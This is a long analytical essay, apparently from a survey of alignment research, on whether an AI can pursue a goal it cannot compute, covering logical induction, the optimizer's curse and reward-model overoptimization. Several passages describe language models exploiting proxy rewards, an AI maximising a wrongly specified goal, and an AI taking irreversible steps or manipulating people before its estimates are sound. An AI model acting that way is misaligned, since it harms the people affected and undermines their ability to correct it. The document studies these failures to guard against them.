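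Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, is less hopeful in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. The translator has to score better under the prior than every other possible reporter, and a very strong penalty on running time favours a lookup table of the training answers. To avoid favouring the table, the prior must also give substantial weight to simplicity.

Later work on the problem measures cost by the number of logic gates in a circuit and gives the translator a head start. It uses the fact that a human simulator needs only the part of the predictor that models people, so it would work just as well with a much smaller predictor. The translator needs the rest of the predictor too. If the prior rewards a reporter for needing a large predictor, the condition for preferring the translator changes from

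c(translator) < c(simulator)

to

c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(rest of predictor)

where c is the number of gates. If the predictor has a million gates and its model of people uses 100,000 of them, the translator can be almost 900,000 gates larger than the simulator and still win. But the simulator wins if translation needs more than that. A simulator could also claim part of the head start by checking cheaply that it was attached to the full predictor and refusing to work with a smaller one. Nobody has found such a check or proved that it can't exist.

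## Can an agent pursue a goal whose value it cannot compute?

Even if a definition does refer to the intended person, the AI can't carry out the calculation, so it has to act on a guess about the result. Leake sees nothing unusual in this. In the dialogue that explains QACI, a character called Ritsuko asks whether another character, Shinji, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Anyone who knows Shinji can guess, even if the question is phrased so that answering it literally would require the history of the universe.

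Another character objects that people can guess what Shinji is thinking because they are human like him, and an AI is not. Ritsuko answers that the AI could ask people. She doubts that it would need to ask often, but thinks that being able to ask shows it could make reasonable guesses. Her answer fits badly with another part of Leake's plan, in which the first AI is in a sealed box and outputs a single action. That AI can't ask anyone before it acts, so it would have to guess well enough on its own to choose an action that builds a better AI, and leave any questions to its successor.

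*The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 forum post, goes further. It predicts that any AI that keeps improving itself will end up with a very good model of human values, whether or not it cares about them, because people are part of the world it models. Designers therefore only have to give the AI a goal that points to human values, without knowing what those values are. In this account, an AI given QACI would quickly see that the definition mostly reduces to human values and would start building a utopia. If the designers had pointed at the wrong thing, the AI would see that just as quickly and maximise it anyway.

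This argument works only if the AI knows what people value, which it can learn by observing them, and also knows that a particular calculation, which nobody has run, would give roughly the same result. An AI could be an expert on what people value and still have no firm opinion about what that calculation would give.

A commenter on the post suggests that an AI with a perfect pointer to good values could still make a catastrophic mistake before it understood its goal. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Mao Zedong may have had a pointer to good values and misjudged what it implied, though they may instead have had bad values. The post's author blames such disasters mainly on human overconfidence and expects an AI to be more rational, but is only 60% confident of this.

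### What it means to act on a guess

The claim that an agent can pursue such a goal has a more exact form. Let U(a) be the score that the goal gives to an action a. This is a fixed number, but the agent can't compute it. After n steps of thought, the agent has some degree of belief, Pₙ, in each statement of the form "U(a) = u". It then picks the action with the highest estimate:

Eₙ[U(a)] = Σᵤ u · Pₙ(U(a) = u)

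If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the estimate is the agent's confidence that the score is 1. If an agent is 70% confident that one action would score 1 and 40% confident that another would, it picks the first, though it may be wrong about both.

The uncertainty here is *logical uncertainty*, which an agent can reduce by thinking, without any new observations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and thinking won't tell them how the coin landed. They are logically uncertain if they know the input but haven't worked out the output, perhaps because the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

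Ordinary probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the mathematics works out to. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the digit is a 7", because a true mathematical statement follows from any statement. The laws of probability require us to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of the statement that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In the same way, an agent that obeyed these laws exactly would already know U(a) for every action a. Leake therefore keeps logical uncertainty out of the definition of QACI, which assigns weights to hypotheses about the world and leaves beliefs about the mathematics to the AI.

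Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that an agent can have coherent preferences even if no program could compute its utility. He requires only that the agent have an expected value for each event it can think about, and that these values be consistent with one another. He rejects the view that a rational agent has a function that takes a full description of the world and computes how good that world is.

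His example is a button that is worth 10 points if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can't compute this utility, because in a world where nobody presses the button it would keep looking forever. But the agent can still estimate it. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will press the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its first estimate is 0. After three days without a press, the probability that it ever will has fallen to 1/9, and the estimate to about −7.8. Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so the agent presses it.

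A reviewer of Demski's post replied with a case where the agent cannot compute even the estimate. Someone chooses a random program on the first day, and the button goes down on the day that program halts. Anyone can follow events by running the program, but the probability that the button ever goes down equals the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. A value pointer that takes finitely many steps avoids this extreme. Computing its exact expected value may still take as much computation as evaluating the goal itself, so the agent needs a way to make reasonable inexact estimates.

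### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction* as a standard for such estimates. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, at which it will buy or sell. The price is its degree of belief, so 50 cents means 50% confidence. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences.

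The traders are programs that read the prices each day and place orders. A trader's running time on day n can grow no faster than some power of n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits the market.

This leads to sensible beliefs. Suppose a list of sentences is easy to write down and every sentence on it turns out to be provable. If the reasoner keeps selling shares in them for 90 cents, a trader can repeatedly buy one, wait for the proof and collect a dollar. The trader never risks more than the price of one share, and its profits have no limit. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences must therefore approach $1.

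Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the standard. It combines the traders into a single large trader, giving each a limited budget and less weight the further down the list it is. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, however the sentences turn out, so the total gain over all time is at most one dollar. Since the large trader can't exploit the market, and it contains a fixed fraction of each trader's orders, no single trader can exploit the market either.

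Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and there is no general proof that it never prints anything else. The theorem-prover can check each case only by running the program. The standard implies that a logical inductor will eventually be confident about the nth case by day n, however long the program would take to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. The standard also implies that even if the inductor can't tell which of the three numbers the program will print, its probabilities for them will come to add up to about 1.

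When no fast method reveals a pattern, a logical inductor uses the overall frequency as its probability. For example, if nobody can predict very late digits of π, it gives each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. These probabilities act as prices for bets, so if they stayed lower, a trader could keep buying bets on 7 and make money on average.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind in their 2017 summary, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They designed logical inductors to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the other ten followed, which is a good reason to take the standard seriously. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still offers this standard as an answer to how an agent should judge what an unfamiliar program will do before it has a proof, and an AI with a value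 pointer faces that question because its own goal is such a program.

### Eventually, but nobody can say when

All of these guarantees are about what happens eventually. When Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error, its prices stay within that margin after some day, with no limit on how late that day can be. They also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't stop a market from meeting the standard, so a logical inductor could have absurd beliefs for the first trillion days. An AI that has to act on a particular day therefore has no guarantee that its beliefs on that day are reasonable.

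No general formula can fill this gap. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of a dollar (above 99 cents, for example). We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against these deadlines. If the price were too low after a deadline, the sentence would have no proof. No program can decide provability for every sentence, so no such formula exists. This doesn't rule out a useful deadline for one particular goal, but the theory doesn't provide one.

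The algorithm is also unusable in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal", and nobody can direct it to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture or a decision an agent faces. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which nobody can run but which describes an ideal that practical methods can imitate.

An inductor with a value pointer would also be short of examples. An inductor learns about the program that prints 0, 1 or 2 from the early cases, which the theorem-prover can run in full. With QACI, even the first case would require simulating a universe. The inductor would have to learn from watching people instead, because nearly all the available evidence about what a person would say comes from there. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that some of the shares could be bets on the pixels of a webcam image, which would let one market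 learn from both observation and proof. A value pointer depends on this extension, which they left for later work.

Turning beliefs into decisions is also difficult. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions, repeatedly tests every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to act, and follows those whose predictions of high reward come true. This works when the agent sees its rewards, but an agent with a value pointer never sees its score, and Leake's AI makes only one decision. Demski also warns that in a version of the button problem where waiting has some benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing forever. It would always believe that it would press eventually, and its beliefs would remain consistent.

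### Some goals may be out of reach for the people who build the agent

In a discussion with Christiano about his 2012 goal, Vanessa Kosoy argued that an agent's goal has to belong to a class of problems for which good estimates exist. She was working on *optimal predictors*, whose estimates are as good as any efficient algorithm can produce. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) presents the theory as a Bayesian notion of approximation.

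Every function has an optimal predictor, but in general it needs *advice*, which is information that somebody has to work out beforehand and build in. Working out the advice can take as many resources as computing the function. An agent with an arbitrarily difficult goal could therefore exist, but nobody could build one. The agent would have enough resources to use the advice, but its builders would not have enough to work it out.

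In QACI, the advice would be an answer file that might be only a few megabytes long. An AI that had the file could score any action by putting it into the formula in the file. But the file would be hard to get, because somebody would have to extract it from a simulated universe.

The simulation in Christiano's goal takes a fixed amount of computation, T. If the very broad class of problems solvable in exponential time had an optimal predictor that needed no advice, the computation an AI needed would depend only on some power of log T. For T = 10¹²⁰, the base-2 logarithm is about 399, and even its cube is only about 64 million. Kosoy thinks such a predictor is unlikely, and she sees nothing in Christiano's simulation that would allow a predictor for an easier class to be used instead.

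Kosoy is interested in an easier class of *generatable* problems, for which we can efficiently produce random questions together with their answers. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can multiply two primes to get a number whose factors they know. We can then train a learning program on as many such pairs as we need. Kosoy hoped to define a goal in this class by simulating many agents with known aims, training a program to infer those aims from the agents' behaviour, and then applying the program to a human.

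Christiano doubted that this would work, because the simulated agents would have to look like humans to the program, and he expected people to build powerful AI well before they could simulate anything so complex. He also pointed out that an optimal estimate can be useless. For example, a goal might give a low score to any text that contains a hidden message. If the message is hidden well enough, no efficient program can tell the text from a random one, so even the best estimate is the same for both. Kosoy agreed that generating examples wasn't enough, and then asked for a program that produces a situation, waits for the agent's action, and gives an estimate of its score that is right on average.

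They also disagreed about which of these goals people can pursue. Christiano thought that a person could try to maximise the result of an elaborate process of reflection that nobody could simulate, and do so "to the best of their abilities". Kosoy replied that people can pursue only very special goals of this type. She argued that our intuitions about mathematics come from experience with statements that have short proofs or refutations, and would do very poorly on other statements. Christiano accepted that an optimal predictor for such a goal almost certainly isn't available, but thought it would be enough if the agent did well on shorter-term problems, such as gathering resources, and made an honest attempt at the rest.

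Kosoy's argument is convincing against the general claim that a capable enough agent can pursue any goal we can define, but it is less decisive about a particular goal. As she notes, complexity classes describe how the resources needed grow with the size of the problem, so an algorithm can count as efficient and still have a fixed overhead too large for anyone to run it. Conversely, chess on boards of any size is extremely hard, but good estimates are available for the standard board.

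Asked years later why he had replaced his 2012 definition with one that relies on easier predictions, Christiano said it wasn't clear that an AI able to acquire power would be able to reason about the old one. This is a serious concession, because the case for a pointer assumes that an AI gains both abilities together. An AI can learn engineering, persuasion and strategy from problems where it finds out whether it succeeded, but it never finds out whether it judged its own goal correctly. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* observes that an AI able to guess the results of simulated universes could also design dangerous nanotechnology. That seems right, but being able to design nanotechnology wouldn't show that an AI could guess those results.

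### A chess move and a hash

Comparing two goals that are short to write but impossible to evaluate shows what an estimate needs. In each, an agent playing White in chess must choose a move. The first goal scores a move 1 if White can force a win after it, and 0 otherwise. The second goal's score doesn't depend on the rules of chess. It is computed with a *hash function*, a standard procedure that scrambles any text into a string of fixed length. The function is applied to the move, written as text, then to the result, and so on, 2²⁰⁰ times in total, and the score is the last bit of the final string.

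The hash function should produce strings of at least 512 bits. With 256 bits, the strings would probably start to repeat after about 2¹²⁸ rounds, and the agent could skip the rest by working out the length of the cycle.

Evaluating the second goal takes about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ rounds. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't help, and at a billion rounds per second the calculation would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years. Chess takes far more computation than the hash if the agent examines all of Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines of play. With a table of every position, chess would be easier than the hash but still infeasible.

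How well an agent can guess doesn't depend on how much computation an exact answer would take. In chess, a move that gives away the queen for nothing is probably worse than one that doesn't, and a program can detect this in microseconds. Its estimates differ from move to move, so it has a reason to prefer some moves. A good hash function provides no such clues, because changing one letter of the text changes about half the bits of the result in a way that nobody knows how to predict.

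A logical inductor that found no pattern would eventually give every move a probability of one half. That belief is reasonable, but it doesn't help the agent choose a move. With 30 legal moves, at least one almost certainly scores 1, yet the agent has no reason to prefer any of them and gets 1 only half the time. More intelligence wouldn't help unless it led to a shortcut. As with chess, it is only a conjecture that no shortcut exists, but cryptographers have spent decades looking for patterns in standard hash functions.

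A goal can also combine the two, and the part the agent cannot compute does little harm if it carries little weight. If chess counted for nine tenths of the score and the hash for one tenth, the agent would play good chess and guess the hash. It would lose about 0.05 points on average compared with an agent that knew both answers.

An agent therefore needs evidence about the goal that takes little compute to get. It can get such evidence if it meets Kosoy's condition of being able to generate examples. In chess, tablebases supply positions whose value we know, though these may differ from the positions that arise in play. Christiano raises the same worry about logic puzzles built around a known solution, since they look different from random ones. For the hash, nobody can produce an example without doing all 2²⁰⁰ rounds. Examples with fewer rounds are easy to make, but they provide no evidence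 about the result after all the rounds.

### Is reflection more like chess or more like a hash?

If a goal depends on what a person would conclude after long reflection, brief reflection is probably good evidence about some questions, but it may be very weak evidence about others. Hardly anyone would expect a sane and decent person to conclude, after a thousand years of thought, that an AI should have poisoned the water supply. But philosophers who have studied for decades whether a huge population with modest lives is better than a small one with excellent lives still disagree, and a person's final view might depend on which argument they happened to hear first.

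A hash is unpredictable because it is sensitive to small details of its input. If two nearly identical people, given slightly different books in the first year, usually ended up with the same view, an AI could learn a lot about that view from ordinary evidence about the person. If they usually ended up with unrelated views, the AI would have to know every detail of the simulation. Nobody has ever reflected for a thousand years, so there is no direct evidence. *The formal goal is a pointer* puts 60% confidence on the claim that just about everyone would converge on nearly the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. If so, every thoughtful person is evidence about the verdict. A commenter disagrees, because a person living in a normal society may have different values from the same person "given-keys-to-the-universe". On that view, an AI could know someone's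 everyday opinions perfectly and still misjudge what they would conclude with the powerful computer in Christiano's simulated environment.

QACI might suffer less from this unpredictability, because it averages over many near-copies of the person. If chance leads half of them to one view and half to the other, the average score is near the middle. The AI's middling estimate is then close to the truth, whereas the estimate of an agent with the hash goal is always half a point off. Averaging doesn't help if all the copies reach the same surprising conclusion.

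An agent can also have good reasons to prefer one action while knowing nothing about the verdict, as Christiano's remark about gathering resources suggests. Suppose an AI thinks the person is equally likely to favour plan A or plan B. If it commits everything to A now, it will score 1 or 0, so its expected score is 0.5. If it keeps its options open, it loses a tenth of its resources but may learn the answer before it has to choose. If it is sure to learn the answer, its expected score from waiting is 0.9. The AI can therefore act sensibly for a long time without an opinion on the final question, for example by keeping people safe and giving them time to think.

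Waiting has this advantage only if the AI learns something in the meantime. If it will know no more about the verdict later than it does now, waiting is worth only 0.45, and the AI should pick a plan at random and save its resources. An agent with the hash goal is permanently in that position. For a reflection-based goal, better evidence could arrive as real people continue to think, as long as the AI doesn't first disturb their thinking or take an irreversible step. An AI that treats its early estimates as the goal itself can both disturb people's thinking and act irreversibly before that evidence arrives.

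### The right answer and a way of finding it

Moral philosophers have faced a similar problem. Act-utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, and critics have long objected that nobody can calculate all the consequences before acting. R. Eugene Bales answered in a 1971 article, *Act-Utilitarianism*, that the objection confuses an account of what makes actions right with a procedure for making decisions. Philosophers now call these a *criterion of rightness* and a *decision procedure*. A criterion can be correct even if it would be foolish to apply it directly.

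Peter Railton developed the idea in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He describes a man named Juan who travels to see his wife when he could have given the fare to charity. Juan acts out of affection, without calculating the consequences of each visit, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life with good consequences and leaves open how much calculating that involves.

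A value pointer can serve as a criterion in the same way. The AI would follow rules of thumb, such as "don't do what nearly everyone would hate", because it believes they lead to actions the pointer would score highly. This answers the objection that a goal nobody can compute cannot affect what an agent does.

But a criterion doesn't come with a decision procedure, and the hash example shows that a clear criterion can have none that beats tossing a coin. Juan also has an advantage over the AI, because he can see when his habits hurt people and change them. A chess program's programmers can see when it loses, and in endings they can check its moves against the tablebase. If an AI's rules of thumb had drifted away from a thousand-year verdict, it could compare them only with the views of people who had thought for much less time, and where the two disagreed, it would have to decide which was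 mistaken.

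## What goes wrong when an agent acts on estimates of its goal?

An agent's estimates can be right on average and still be too high for the action it chooses. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is usually the highest partly because the action is good and partly because the error happened to be large and positive. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen action can fall well short of its estimate.

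Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which the EA Forum page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulated figures for that case, but the pattern still holds.

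### A hundred actions

Suppose an agent compares 100 actions. Their true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's estimate of each action is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. On average, the action with the highest estimate has an estimate of about 3.55 but a true value of about 1.77.

These figures come from two short formulas. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. If the errors have variance v, the estimates have variance 1 + v, so for the chosen action

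average estimate = 2.51 × √(1 + v)

average true value = 2.51 / √(1 + v)

If the agent thinks harder and cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25, the average estimate falls to about 2.80 and the average true value rises to about 2.24. Perfect evaluation would give about 2.51 for both.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least the highest of the average estimates. It also relates the bias to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the noise in its data.

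The agent can correct its expectations by *shrinking* each estimate towards the average value of all actions. In this example the average is 0, and the corrected estimate is

E[V | s] = s / (1 + v)

where s is the raw estimate and V is the true value. With v = 1, a raw estimate of 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is what the agent actually gets on average. Smith and Winkler describe Bayesian corrections of this kind as "disciplined skepticism".

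A well-calibrated Bayesian agent doesn't need to correct its estimate for having chosen the action with the highest one. Its estimate of each action's value is already the average given all its evidence. The choice depends only on that evidence, so it gives the agent no new information, and the estimate is still right on average.

Shrinking removes the disappointment, but the agent still loses about 0.7 points because it doesn't know which action is best. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomised experiments, calls this kind of loss regret. It shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to reduce regret or the bias in the winner's estimate.

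When some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinking them can also change which action the agent should choose. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6. The agent should take the second action, even though its original estimate was lower.

All this requires the agent to model its own errors correctly. Suppose it believes its error variance is 0.25 when it is really 1. It expects about 2.84 from the action it chooses but gets 1.77 on average. If leaving things alone were worth 2, the agent would usually act anyway and end up with less. With the right error variance, it would act only when a raw estimate was above 4, which happens in about one in five sets of 100 actions.

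Companies can learn from experience how large their errors are. At Meta, the experiments that look good enough to launch tend to have exaggerated results, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use data to decide how far to shrink each result. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the prior, arguably even more when people select the winners. An agent with a value pointer never sees the true scores of its options, so it could only learn how large its errors are on other questions. Its errors about a thousand-year reflection may be quite different.

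### When the largest errors win

With normal errors, comparing more actions helps on average, although the disappointment grows as fast as the true value of the chosen action. In the example, comparing 10,000 actions instead of 100 would raise that true value from 1.77 to about 2.72, and comparing a million would raise it to about 3.44.

Occasional huge errors can reverse this. Suppose the agent completely misunderstands one action in 1,000 and estimates its value as a random number between 10 and 1,000, unrelated to the true value. Whenever such an action is among the options, the agent chooses it, and its true value averages 0.

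| Actions compared | Chance that the agent misunderstands none | Average true value of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | Almost 0 |

A moderate search does well here, but a very thorough one does no better than picking at random. An agent that knew about these misunderstandings would ignore every estimate above 10, because its ordinary errors almost never produce one that large. An agent that assumed its errors were normally distributed would shrink an estimate of 1,000 to 500 and confidently act on it.

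Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study estimates whose errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true values have much lighter tails than the errors, the average true value of actions with estimates above some threshold returns to the average of all actions as the threshold rises. This is because a very high estimate is then most likely due to a huge error.

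*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains the boundary between safe and unsafe errors by comparing the probabilities of errors of slightly different sizes. For a standard normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9. A very high estimate is therefore much more likely if the action is good, because it then requires a slightly smaller error. For a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, each extra point of error reduces the probability by the same factor, about 2.7. For the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times less likely than an error of 9. An error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99, so a very high estimate gives almost no information about the action.

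When the true values have an upper limit, as Gui and colleagues assume, more search brings the chosen action's average true value up to that limit if the errors are normal. With Laplace errors it levels off below the limit, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the average of all actions.

The result can be even worse if bad actions are harder to evaluate than good ones. The highest estimates then tend to be for bad actions, because those estimates have larger errors. Gui and colleagues simulated normal errors that were larger for worse options, and in the worst case the chosen option was much worse than a random one. The estimates in one failing case still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, so a test of how well an agent ranks ordinary options could miss the problem. Drastic and unfamiliar plans are probably both worse on average than ordinary ones and harder to evaluate,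 so this is a realistic worry for a value pointer.

### Evidence from language models

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a network that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. To study what happens when a chatbot optimizes too hard for these scores, researchers replace the people with a large "gold" reward model and train a smaller "proxy" on its outputs. The gold model represents a goal that takes too much work to evaluate, and the proxy represents an estimate of that goal.

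Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did the best-known early experiment. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot to earn higher scores. The other was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With either method, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The fitted curves for the gold score are

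best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised chatbot's answers have moved from the original's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

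Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues derived the shrinkage formula for normal errors and noted that such errors alone could never make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the ones the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

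More recent work finds the same kind of decline, but not in every case. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) found that true reward under best-of-n eventually falls as n grows, and that choosing n carefully reduces the damage. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct, with up to 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One model did best with two answers and lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy by 32. For three others, any selection made the results worse, by 8 to 17 points at 32 answers.

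The good results are reassuring only for searches of about that size. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of answers, n, is about 1/δ. A flaw that affects one answer in a million would have almost no effect with 32 answers, but could determine which answer a much larger search selects.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the 2022 experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theoretical model, the gain over the original chatbot can be at most

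σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the gold scores, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. More optimisation stops helping once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. The limit has the same form as the average highest value among many normal draws, and Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to picking the best of a set of random draws using noisy comparisons.

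They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and the best gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Under either formula, the score rises very slowly as M grows. If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling the gain achieved with 300,000 comparisons would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

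Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open-source reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But their guarantee of good results requires the errors to be independent of true quality, and they doubt that this is the case.

The usual safeguard is to limit how far the chatbot moves from its original behaviour, but this can fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from its original behaviour and no real improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses exact calculations in a small model to show that it also matters which answers the proxy gets wrong. When the proxy overrated answers that were initially rare, true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as optimisation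 increased. When it instead overrated an answer that was already common, true reward fell from the start as optimisation and selection grew stronger.

### Limits of the comparison

The gold model takes little compute to run, so researchers can see where its score peaks and stop optimizing there. Most proposed corrections depend on access to gold scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a few gold scores to adjust how a proxy is used, and Gui and colleagues' test for bad tails needs answers marked as right or wrong. With a value pointer, nobody can obtain even one gold score.

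The gold model's scores aren't anyone's considered judgement either. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is the gap between the labels and what people want, which their experiment can't measure. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. The gold model and the proxy are both language models, so they may share blind spots that a person wouldn't have, or would lose after long reflection.

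An agent with a value pointer has an advantage over best-of-n, which maximises the proxy's score without allowing for the possibility that it is wrong. The agent's goal is the pointer's actual result, so an estimate is only evidence about that result. The agent therefore has a reason to shrink high estimates and to be suspicious of strange plans that score extremely well. It could do much better than the chatbots in these experiments, provided it has a good idea of when its estimates fail.

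A more capable agent might also do worse, because it can search more cleverly. Gao and colleagues caution that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Acting before the estimate is good

An agent's estimates may improve with time, but some actions can't be undone. Leake calls this problem *continuous alignment* and lists it among the unsolved problems of QACI. A goal might lead to good results for every AI above some level of ability, but an AI that starts below that level might destroy what people value before it becomes capable enough to realise that it shouldn't.

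*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a scale for such mistakes. Its first reference point is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and its second is the much lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase ends slightly below the first point. A catastrophe moves the world a large part of the way to the second by undoing the benefits of what people have done so far. On this view, the agent should start by assigning a low expected value to an untested plan to rearrange the world, and should shrink its estimate of the plan's value towards that starting value.

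In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same researchers study an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed approximation of what its designer wants. They prove that to avoid catastrophe, the approximation must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the possible environments, and D grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. If no single outcome is likely to be achievable, the approximation has to cover a huge number of alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of safe alternatives.

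The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, whereas real preferences follow patterns. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the groups remain unrelated. The theorem also assumes that the approximation contains no information about the world beyond what the designer's preferences already imply. A value pointer breaks this assumption because its content comes from the world. The argument seems more relevant to an AI that estimates its goal from limited data about people and then maximises that estimate without revising it. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuously learning preferences as one remedy. They also show that even a poor approximation can do some good if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard.

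Of the remedies, keeping options open follows most directly from the agent's own goal. Suppose a drastic action gains 1 point if the agent has understood its goal correctly and loses 100 if it hasn't. The agent should act only if it is more than 99% confident that it has understood. If it could instead wait until it knew for certain, and lose only a hundredth of the gain by waiting, it should act now only if it is more than 99.99% confident.

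This protects people only if the agent's confidence is accurate, and an AI at an early stage has had the least chance to check that. The optimiser's curse makes the problem worse, because an agent that searches thousands of drastic plans for one that clears the 99.99% threshold will tend to find the plan whose risk it has underestimated most.

The agent could also defer to people by proposing an action and letting them veto it. In the example with 100 actions, an error variance of 1 and a value of 2 for doing nothing, always taking the best-looking action gives 1.77 on average. If people could reliably tell when an action was worse than doing nothing, a veto would raise the average to about 2.2, which is also better than never acting. Real people would make mistakes, and they might reject something that they would approve of after long reflection. It is reasonable to accept such rejections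 when the action would be irreversible, as long as the AI doesn't manipulate people into agreeing. A veto is hard to combine with the boxed AI in Leake's plan, though, because the people reviewing its one action may not understand what the action would do.

In the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, the post's author proposes adapting Vanessa Kosoy's *Hippocratic principle* to QACI. The principle requires that an AI not make things worse than if it had left the user to handle them alone. This comparison relies on the user's beliefs, so an overconfident AI can't justify a risky plan by its own estimates. It also rules out good plans that the user wrongly believes would fail.

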